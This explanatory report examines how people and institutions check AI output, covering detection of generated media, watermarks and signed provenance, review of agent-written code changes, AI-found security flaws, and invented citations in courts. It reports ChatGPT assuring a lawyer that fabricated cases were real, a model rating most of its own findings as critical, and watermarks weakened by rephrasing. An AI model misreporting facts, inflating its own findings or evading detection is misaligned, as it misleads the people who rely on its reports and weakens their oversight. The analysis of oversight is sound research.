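Pairing feedback with a small bonus produced the clearest improvement. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and found out at once whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's faulty advice 42% of the time, still less than half, while the others rejected it 20% of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Because the experiment combined money with feedback, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

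Most workplaces can't provide such feedback on real cases, because nobody knows the right answer in time, but they could plant cases with known errors. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage and then tells the screener whether she missed one. A housing association could add a few recommendations with known mistakes to the manager's thirty and tell her which ones she had approved before any letters went out. She would have more errors to find and would learn from the ones she missed, and the association would know her catch rate. But checking the planted files would take time she already lacks for the real ones.

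## Can people tell generated text and images from authentic ones?

Planting mistakes would test whether the housing manager notices wrong figures, but not whether she could spot a forged doctor's letter in a tenant's file. Anyone can now have a chatbot write such a letter in seconds. But she couldn't reject a letter just because a chatbot wrote it, since a doctor may have supplied the facts and had the chatbot write the letter.

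An item can be inauthentic without any AI, for example when someone posts a real photograph of an old flood and says it was taken last night. Most experiments only have people judge whether AI made an item. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had readers rate news texts on two separate scales, human or machine and legitimate or fake, because a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation.

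### How well people do

Most of these experiments use about as many generated items as real ones, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found people's accuracy at spotting deepfakes (realistic media that AI has made or altered) was near that level. For still pictures of faces, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found 56.1% accuracy.

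Some recent results are much better. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 adults real portraits and portraits made by two leading image generators of July 2025. Participants were right 85.2% of the time, although accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. But in Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people averaged only 54%. Kim and Kim tested portraits and Pavão chose difficult pictures, so neither figure measures how well people do with the images they see every day.

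Experience with chatbots makes a large difference in recognizing AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six older experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-written self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), four people who rarely or never wrote with chatbots did about the same, flagging 57% of AI-written articles but also 52% of human ones. Five people who often wrote with chatbots caught 93% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. But one of the five caught only 17% of articles by a newer model, and none after software had disguised them.

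Teaching experience may not be enough to reliably identify AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. Loth and colleagues' 1,054 participants couldn't tell AI and human writing apart at all, but about 98% of the texts were machine-written. Fewer than 50 judgements were of human writing, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

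Fraudsters use cloned voices on the phone. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, copied 220 voices with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. When 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real, they correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Another 304 heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They judged a clone and the real voice to be the same person about 80% of the time. Like a parent who answers a fraudulent call, these listeners didn't know that some voices were artificial.

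Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers could tell AI-generated videos from real ones 60% of the time. They recognised 79% of clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had made from a written description. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed clips of everyday scenes to 973 Americans, who judged 62.5% correctly. Their average confidence in each answer was 64%, close to their average accuracy. Overconfident participants were more willing to share the clips.

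#### Training and warnings

Training helps somewhat. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), seeing a few examples raised people's detection of AI images from 42% to 56%. Their accuracy on real images also rose slightly, so they weren't just calling more images fake. Stockner and colleagues put average accuracy at 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection. Kim and Kim's summary of earlier work suggests that practice with feedback helps more than lists of telltale signs, and that neither awareness nor payment improved detection in one deepfake experiment. Training may go out of date because a new generator may not make the mistakes people learned to look for.

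Combining many people's answers can work better than relying on one person. *Warning*, a 2023 study of speech deepfakes, measured how often a random fake drew a more suspicious answer than a random genuine clip. This happened about 74% of the time with individual answers and about 95% of the time with answers averaged across listeners. Listening to examples beforehand made almost no difference. But having many people check every clip takes far more time, and checking time is already scarce.

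### Automatic detectors and the base rate

Developers typically build a detector by training a program on many items labelled as real or generated. The program learns which features distinguish them and gives each new item a score. Whoever runs it chooses a cut-off above which an item counts as generated. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items.

Detectors can fail on material unlike their training examples. In *Warning*, speech detectors separated real from fake speech perfectly under conditions like those in their training but did worse than chance under other conditions. Russell and colleagues found that two freely available text detectors caught only 7% and 23% of disguised articles.

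The best text detectors have since become very accurate. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, compared general-purpose AI models with Pangram, a commercial detector. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini one. (One of the paper's authors works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind.)

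Such low false-alarm rates matter because most items may be genuine. Suppose an insurer runs 1,000 photographs through a detector that is right 90% of the time on both real and generated pictures. If 5% are generated, the detector flags 45 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 real ones, so about two-thirds of its 140 flags are wrong. If half are generated, it flags 450 of them and 50 real ones, so 90% of its flags are right. To judge how likely a flag is to be right, the insurer needs to know roughly how common generated photographs are among its claims.

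The same calculation applies to real detectors. Kim and colleagues tested 19 AI models on portraits. Claude Fable 5 caught every fake but also flagged 22.7% of real photographs as fake. GPT-5.6 Sol missed some fakes but flagged very few real photographs.

| Detector | Generated items caught | Real items flagged | Flags that are wrong if 5% are generated | Flags that are wrong if 50% are generated |
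|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's example | 90% | 10% | 68% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5, portraits | 100% | 22.7% | 81% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, portraits | 87% | 1.5% | 25% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, text | 97% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

The 1.5% figure comes from one mistake among 66 real photographs, so the true rate could be several times higher. The text figure may also be too low. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram judged to be human, though AI may have written some of them. A university that checks 200,000 honest essays a year would make 20 false accusations at a rate of 0.01% and 1,000 at a rate of 0.5%.

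Many texts are also only partly written by AI. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that AI had polished as AI prose, even if the polishing changed only about 2% of the words, whereas Pangram ignores light editing. The university would have to decide how much AI help it allows before it could act on either detector's result.

### Watermarks and signed records

A detector infers an item's origin from the item itself. Developers and camera makers can instead record the origin when the item is made.

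A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to its output. Sarfraz and colleagues note that Google's video generator Veo 3 adds one called SynthID. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the AI model picks more often from the favoured half. In ordinary writing, about 100 of 200 words would come from the favoured halves, and 140 would do so by chance less than once in ten million times. The same proportion in a 20-word message (14 words) would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so short texts are hard to identify. Rephrasing also weakens the pattern. If someone rephrases half of the 200-word text, the count falls to about 120, which ordinary writing reaches about three times in a thousand.

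Watermarks depend on the developer's cooperation. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can often switch the watermark off, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person made the text or image.

Signed provenance records can cover genuine material as well. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. If a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard, the camera writes a record called a manifest, which can include the time, the device and how it captured the image. The camera also adds to the manifest a *hash*, a short code calculated from the picture. An altered picture would almost certainly produce a different hash. The camera then signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches for the key's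 owner.

When a picture editor crops the photograph, her software adds a second manifest that describes the crop and refers to the first. The software signs this one with its own key. A reader's app can later recalculate the hash and check the signatures. If somebody has since painted a shark into the water, the hashes won't match. AI image generators can also sign their pictures, using a manifest that labels them as AI-generated.

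The manifest is normally embedded in the file, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the manifest, and many apps discard it when they compress a picture. A forger can also delete it. Some systems therefore add a watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest.

A valid signature shows who vouches for a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. The photographer could have staged the scene, or someone could publish the untouched picture with a false caption. If surgeries signed their letters, the housing manager could confirm that one was genuine in seconds instead of making a 15-minute phone call. She would still depend on the doctor to have the dates right, and on the certificate authority, another of Shapiro's guardians, to have checked that the key belonged to a surgery.

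In 2023 Leica began selling a camera that signs its pictures this way, and Google's Pixel 10 phones followed in 2025. The number of such devices is a poor measure of how often the records help anyone, because a record must survive every copy and the viewer's app must display it.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Organisations that publish deepfakes must say that AI made or altered them. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception relies on human review, although reviewers may miss most of the errors.

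A regulation that took effect in July postponed other parts of the Act, but the law firm Cobalt notes that it left the start date for these duties unchanged. Generative systems already on the market got extra time, until 2 December 2026, to begin marking their output, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. It is therefore too early to say how well companies are complying. They can be fined up to 3% of their turnover, PPC Land (2026) reports. The European Commission introduced a voluntary code in June to help them comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

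Since 2 December, the EU has also banned AI "nudification" apps and systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

Rules that require labels on generated content mainly affect companies that obey them. A fraudster who clones a voice won't label it, and once people are used to seeing labels, they may mistake an unlabelled fake for a genuine recording.

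### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real. In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how it could work in international criminal trials. A commander confronted with a video of himself giving an unlawful order could say that someone had cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, he may delay the trial and force the court into expensive arguments between experts.

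In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran five survey experiments in which over 15,000 Americans learned of a politician's scandal and then read a response. False claims of misinformation helped politicians keep support when people had read about the scandal, but did little or nothing when they had seen a video of it.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that this was partly because many participants already knew the videos. In a German-language study, they showed 182 people genuine footage of one of two little-known American politicians slurring their words, and told them the politician was drunk. Participants then read a made-up response, either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the politicians 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake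 claim, but only about 3 after the apology.

But an apology confirms the accusation, so it may have lowered the scores by itself. In the study's own analysis, people thinking the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference. The experiment also doesn't show whether lying works better than silence.

People can also doubt a claim that footage is fake. In 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed footage as an AI fake made by his opponents. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that the public mostly distrusted his statement, with one person replying that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake his voice.

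*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a recording is fake even though a detector has passed it. If 50 of 1,000 unsigned recordings are fake, a detector that is right 90% of the time passes 855 real recordings and 5 fakes, so a recording it passes has a 0.6% chance of being fake. If half the recordings were fake, the chance would still be only 10%. A viewer who reasons this way would rarely believe a politician's claim that such a recording is fake without other evidence, although fakes may be more common among scandalous videos than among recordings in general.

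If 90% of the 950 real recordings are signed, only 95 real ones remain unsigned. The detector passes about 86 of these and the same 5 fakes, so the chance that an unsigned recording that passes is fake rises to 5.5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this "a price on not signing". Some of the people affected will be honest, such as a witness who has an old phone or is afraid to reveal her identity.

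### What general suspicion costs

People can suspect that authentic media is fake even when no one has lied to them about it. *Face Deepfakes* (2025) describes a real video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, from the end of 2018. People thought it was a deepfake because he spoke unnaturally, and the review links this belief to an attempted coup.

Viewers may already lean toward judging content fake. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, 70% of one group and 89% of another said that when they couldn't decide about an image, they would guess that AI had made it. In a study by Loth and colleagues, readers increasingly answered "fake" after about 30 texts, apparently because they were tired, which fits Luhmann's observation that distrust, like trust, saves effort.

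When most material is real, people can make more mistakes by rejecting real items than by accepting fakes. In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers wrongly rejected 36% of real clips and accepted 57% of clips generated from a written description. At these rates, viewers shown 1,000 clips, 50 of them generated this way, would reject 342 real clips and accept about 29 fakes.

Error counts don't show whether believing fakes or doubting authentic material does more harm, because the consequences range from none, when someone doubts a real cat video, to the loss of their savings, when they believe a cloned voice. Evidence that political fakes do harm is limited. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that posts with deepfakes drew fewer views than other posts and that mostly small accounts spread them. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*,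 searched for studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour, and found only 22 relevant papers. The harm from general suspicion is no better established. In Grohmann and colleagues' experiment, reading a false deepfake claim didn't measurably lower people's trust in the media.

People can avoid much of the harm from believing fakes and from doubting authentic material by saving their suspicion for requests to do something risky. A mother who gets a call in her daughter's voice asking for money can hang up and ring her daughter's usual number. This takes a minute and doesn't require her to judge how real the voice sounded.

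## Can software projects, science and the courts keep up with the volume?

A mother can check a suspicious call by ringing her daughter back, because such calls are rare, but institutions that accept work from strangers have to deal with every item that arrives. The effort of producing a convincing item used to limit how many they received. Ma argues that science relied on this effort as a rough filter, because a plausible paper took expertise and time, so its existence was some evidence that the author was serious. Changing a complicated program or writing a legal brief full of citations also took work. AI has removed much of that work, but somebody still has to check the result.

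Software projects, science and the courts differ in who does the checking and why.

| | What arrives | Who checks it | Who else has a reason to look for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects | Code changes, reports of security flaws | Maintainers, many of them volunteers | Users, once something breaks |
| Science | Papers | Moderators and unpaid reviewers | Researchers who later build on the work |
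| Courts | Briefs and evidence | Judges and their clerks | The opposing side, straight away |

### Code changes with no recorded reviewer

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can propose a change to a public project by submitting a *pull request*. Other developers may review the proposal, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the program. Since 2025, AI agents have written many of these proposals.

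*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects. It found that 61.4% had no recorded review by either a person or an AI tool. AI tools alone reviewed another 23%, so about 84% had no recorded human involvement. Other papers have since incorrectly cited the 61.4% figure as the share without human review.

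Where the data included both kinds of author in the same projects, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human ones, so this does not look like a collapse of oversight. The main difference was in their comments. About a quarter of those on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on human changes.

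A missing review record doesn't prove that nobody checked a change, because a maintainer can read it closely and merge it without leaving a comment. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives the example of the Airbyte project, where someone other than the author approved only 17 of 162 human changes. The project still merged 152 of the 162, and the author usually did the merging. Its developers approved 72 of 169 agent changes and merged only eight of the 97 they hadn't approved. Anyone counting approvals would conclude that Airbyte supervised agents more closely than people. Across the five projects in that comparison, developers merged 41% of agents' changes and 80% of people's, so they weren't accepting everything the agents submitted.

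Records of human review also depend on whose account submitted the change. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of merged changes people submitted with an agent's help drew no comment or review from any other person, compared with 19.8% of changes people made without an agent. But when an agent submitted the change from its own account, fewer than 2% went without a human comment or review. One likely reason is that the person who gave the agent the task counts as the author when they submit the change themselves, but as another person when the agent submits it, even though they may have read the code equally carefully both times.

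#### Reviewing more, but often alone

Duma and colleagues used a dataset from 2025, when developers were still getting used to agents. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed 2,860 projects until February 2026. Among projects that used agents, the share that merged all of the agents' changes without any recorded human review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Among all merged agent changes, the share without human review fell from over half to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human changes. The typical agent change also waited two to three hours before somebody merged it, up from about 20 minutes.

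This is the best evidence that an institution can adapt to AI-written work within a year. But Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who did the reviewing, and those results are less clear. The first row of the table is higher than the 12% for February because the table averages across projects and covers the whole period, including the early months.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' changes | Human changes |
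|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the person who gave it the task is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes had independent review, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent is only a tool, that person was reviewing their own work, and the figure for agents drops to about 25%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The first makes some sense for catching mistakes, because the developer is reading code they didn't write, although they also want the task finished. But review is also meant to ensure that more than one person understands the program, which doesn't happen when a developer reviews an agent's work alone.

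Projects seem to focus their reviews where they expect trouble. Those that merged some changes without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human changes, the rate was between 8% and 14%, whatever the type.

#### What gets through

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined how often merged code changes were later repaired. Developers or agents fixed a fault in 4.5% of the agents' changes within 30 days. Over a shorter period that allowed a comparison, the figures were 3.7% for agents' changes and 2.3% for people's. Within the same project, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. About 70% of the repairs came from the same agent that had made the original change.

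These rates are low, but they count only faults that somebody noticed within a month. Developers who read less of their project's code may find fewer of its bugs, which would make the project's record look better. The data are from 2025, and newer agents may make fewer mistakes or attempt harder changes.

Companies that sell software tools report a much worse situation. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) collects several of their figures, including some from Faros AI, which it warns sells products in this market. Faros tracked 22,000 developers and found that as teams used more AI, merges without any review rose by 31.3% and the median review took 441.5% longer. The first figure is hard to interpret without a starting point, since it could mean a rise from 4% to about 5.3% or from 40% to about 52.5%. Faros measured teams at work, while Agarwal and colleagues measured public projects, so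 both trends could be real. But the academic finding is safer to rely on because outsiders can re-examine public GitHub records.

### The backlog of security flaws

Maintainers also receive reports from AI of flaws in their existing code. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to search important software for security flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws it finds in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The count on 2 November was as follows.

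| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Some press coverage gives a much lower figure for repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries whose status is "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. Maintainers have therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, not the 4% that the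 lower count suggests.

The apparent pace of fixes also depends on which figure is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between early September and November. But Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put the number of patched flaws at 421 in September, and by that measure maintainers had fixed 208 more by November. The models found 11,813 more possible flaws in the same two months, so the backlog grew quickly on either count.

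There are two queues. The first is at Anthropic, where about 28,400 possible flaws were still waiting for an outside firm to check them, not counting 3,225 that Anthropic had sent straight to maintainers. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The second queue is with the maintainers, who have to understand each report, write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else and release it. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and more than three times as many by November.

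In October, Anthropic began letting projects skip the first queue by signing up to get reports straight from the models, without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It shifts checking from Anthropic's reviewers to the projects' maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck lists as published, curl rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

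The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, so curl's experience suggests that skipping their review makes more work for maintainers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the firms count a bug as real even if the maintainers will never fix it, for instance because no attacker could reach that part of the code. Curl is also only one project. Still, its maintainers had to investigate 19 reports that turned out to need no repair.

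KIberblick runs its own small flaw-finding service, which checks every finding and attaches a demonstration before reporting it. The company says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. It is describing its own product, and 120 reports are far easier to handle than 5,000. But we would expect this result if maintainers' capacity depends partly on how much of the work the sender has already done.

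It is unclear how dangerous the backlog is. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in how people view the project, but its finding suggests that most of the flaws aren't urgent. The finding is weaker evidence about the flaws still awaiting repair, because their details are mostly secret and an attacker with a similar model could find them too.

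### Papers and the people who read them

Volunteer moderators at the paper repository arXiv screen submissions but don't referee them. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October.

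One month is too short to judge the rule, and the total might have risen further without it. But a limit per person doesn't limit the total. It affects only people who would have submitted a third paper, and a co-author can sometimes submit that one instead. If people who used to post one paper a year use AI to post three, the volume triples without anybody reaching the limit.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed several of its rules for 2027. Its committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and show their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each,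 and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

The new rules therefore didn't keep the numbers down, although nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. The increase also doesn't show that the papers are bad, because AI has helped researchers solve problems that were open for decades. But reviewers need at least as long to check a good paper as a bad one. Watching ten minutes of video for each submission would alone take the committee about 278 hours.

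#### Reviews and references

Reviewers can cope with more papers by letting AI write the reviews. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. Such reviews may be accurate, and some reviewers may have read the paper and used AI only to write up their opinion. But an editor who receives three reviews assumes that three people have judged the paper. If the same chatbot wrote two of them, both will tend to miss the same errors, and the editor can't tell that from the reviews.

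An invented reference is much easier to detect, since a search for the title usually shows whether the work exists. Yet expert reviewers still miss them. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI detectors, said it had found about 100 invented references in some 50 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted the previous year. That is only about one accepted paper in a hundred, and a false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but it does show that neither the authors nor anyone else looked up that reference.

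Peer reviewers have little reason to check that a paper's references exist, because they are unpaid, usually anonymous, and gain nothing by finding one that doesn't. Published papers also carry no record of what anyone checked, and most readers assume that the reviewers looked up the references.

### Why courts find invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and chatbots sometimes invent these too. In 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find several of the decisions. The judge fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000.

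Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of cases in which a court found that someone relied on material invented by AI. By early November 2025 it listed about 500 cases, and he was adding a few every day. Even at two a day, the total would now be above 1,200. Many of these filings came from people without a lawyer.

The count covers only invented citations that a court noticed and wrote about, so it can't show what share of filings contain them. A rise could mean that more people are filing invented citations, that courts are getting better at finding them, or both.

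Opposing lawyers are good at finding invented citations because checking serves their interests. A lawyer who has to answer a brief already needs to read the cases it cites. If looking up a citation takes two minutes, checking 30 of them takes an hour, and finding a single invented one may discredit the whole brief and lead the judge to make the other side pay costs. A scientific reviewer could do the same check just as quickly but wouldn't gain anything from it.

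Opposing lawyers can also check the judge's work. In October 2025, two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft court orders containing serious errors. The judges withdrew the orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors.

The system fails when the opposing side doesn't check the citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court found in 2025 that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in one brief were invented. It fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side hadn't noticed the fake quotations either. In a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on two decisions that didn't exist, and the trial judge signed it. The wife appealed, and in 2025 an appeals court threw the order out. If she hadn't been able to afford an appeal, the order would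 probably have stood.

Judges sometimes catch invented citations themselves. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of an insurance dispute in California, wrote in 2025 that the authorities cited in a brief had persuaded him, or at least interested him, but when he looked them up, he found that some didn't exist. He had come close to citing the invented cases in his own order, where other lawyers could have found and relied on them. He ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000.

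Invented citations are also unusually easy to expose. Someone has to read and understand a real decision to discover that a brief misdescribes it, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about what the decision means. Courts may therefore be catching the crudest errors while missing subtler ones. Even so, no comparable database exists for invented references in science, where no one has an opposing lawyer's incentive to look for them.

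### Who bears the cost of each remedy

Software projects, science and the courts have all responded to the volume by changing what they accept, what they ask of submitters, and what they check first. Each change moves some of the work to someone else.

#### Quotas

A quota is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge quality, but for the same reason it restricts good and bad work alike. A researcher who finishes three sound papers in October has to hold one back, while someone with two weak ones can post both. The quota is most restrictive for groups in which one person submits everyone's papers.

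Limiting how many papers count in hiring might work better than limiting submissions. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote about a group of theory faculty who have urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Candidates would then have less reason to write a fourth paper, because it would do little for their careers. But this works only if most committees adopt the rule, because candidates who expect some committees to count papers will keep producing more.

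#### Names and explanations

STOC's submissions are public and named, so authors risk their reputations if they send in work they can't defend. Reviewers can also see who wrote each paper, which may favour well-known researchers over unknown ones. In software, Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) and found that their willingness to spend time on an AI-written change depended on whether a person had explained its purpose, tested it, kept it small and would answer for it afterwards.

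Requiring an explanation is a reasonable way to ration reviewers' attention, and it moves the work back to the person who can do it most easily. Somebody who has just asked an agent for a change can state its purpose in a minute, whereas a reviewer would have to work it out from the code. Osmani quotes a developer who found that reviewing an agent's change made them "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". This is less likely when the submitter has to explain the change.

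But an agent can write the explanation too. A live conversation is harder to fake than a written statement or a rehearsed video. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes holding such conversations at companies that develop AI. Auditors would choose a piece of research or code and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Those people could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. If nobody could explain an important part of the work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

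Auditors would need to question people about only a sample of contributions, and any failure would lead to closer scrutiny. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Nobody has yet tested the proposal. It also needs auditors who understand the work as well as the company's own experts do, and a volunteer project could hardly provide them.

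Such demands may be hardest on newcomers, who have no record of earlier work for reviewers to rely on. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' changes was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of the rejected changes were probably poor AI-written ones, but a beginner who wrote a sound change by hand now has to convince maintainers who have seen many bad ones. Formal rules could at least make maintainers' expectations clear to beginners, but most projects still lack them. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of 118 AI policies among the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. About three-quarters of these policies require a person to be involved, and half require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

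#### Sanctions

A fine puts the cost on whoever skipped the check, but only if somebody discovers the error. Suppose it would take a lawyer an hour, worth $300, to look up the citations in an AI-drafted brief, and one such brief in ten contains an invented case. If opponents always find it and the fine is $5,000, skipping the check costs $500 on average, so she should check. If they find it only half the time, skipping costs $250 and she saves money by not checking. (This leaves out her reputation and her duty to the client, which for most lawyers matter more than the fine.)

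Courts can rely on sanctions because opponents are fairly likely to catch false citations. A journal that imposed the same fine would deter few authors unless it also paid somebody to look up references. Sanctions also affect people unequally. A large law firm can have an assistant check every citation, but a tenant defending herself with a chatbot's help may not know that it invents cases and may lack access to a good legal database.

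Open-source projects can ban an account, but they can't fine anyone. A banned contributor can open another account, so bans do little against people who have no reputation to lose.

#### Triage by risk

Triage means spending limited checking time where an error would do the most harm. Osmani recommends a quick look at minor settings changes and a full review of payment code by someone who knows the system. The projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied already seem to do something similar, reviewing agents' bug fixes more often than agents' tests. Since 26 October 2026, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, reserving its confidential process for serious ones.

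Prioritizing checks by risk works only if somebody can judge the risk beforehand. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of the flaws it found as critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. If nine in ten reports are rated urgent, maintainers can't use the rating to decide where to start. Senders also have a reason to exaggerate, because urgent reports get attention first.

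Osmani describes research on 33,707 agent-written changes in which simple signals, such as a change's size and the types of file it touched, predicted which changes would take a lot of reviewing. These signals are harder to inflate than a severity rating because they come from the change itself. But they predict reviewing effort rather than potential harm, and a one-line change to a password check can do more harm than a thousand lines of new documentation.

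Triage burdens the people who depend on whatever the institution puts last. If maintainers leave a low-severity flaw unrepaired for a year, the few users it affects carry the risk, usually without knowing about it. A project can limit this by also checking a few low-priority items at random, which would show whether its risk ratings are accurate.

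## Does a required human reviewer make automated decisions safer?

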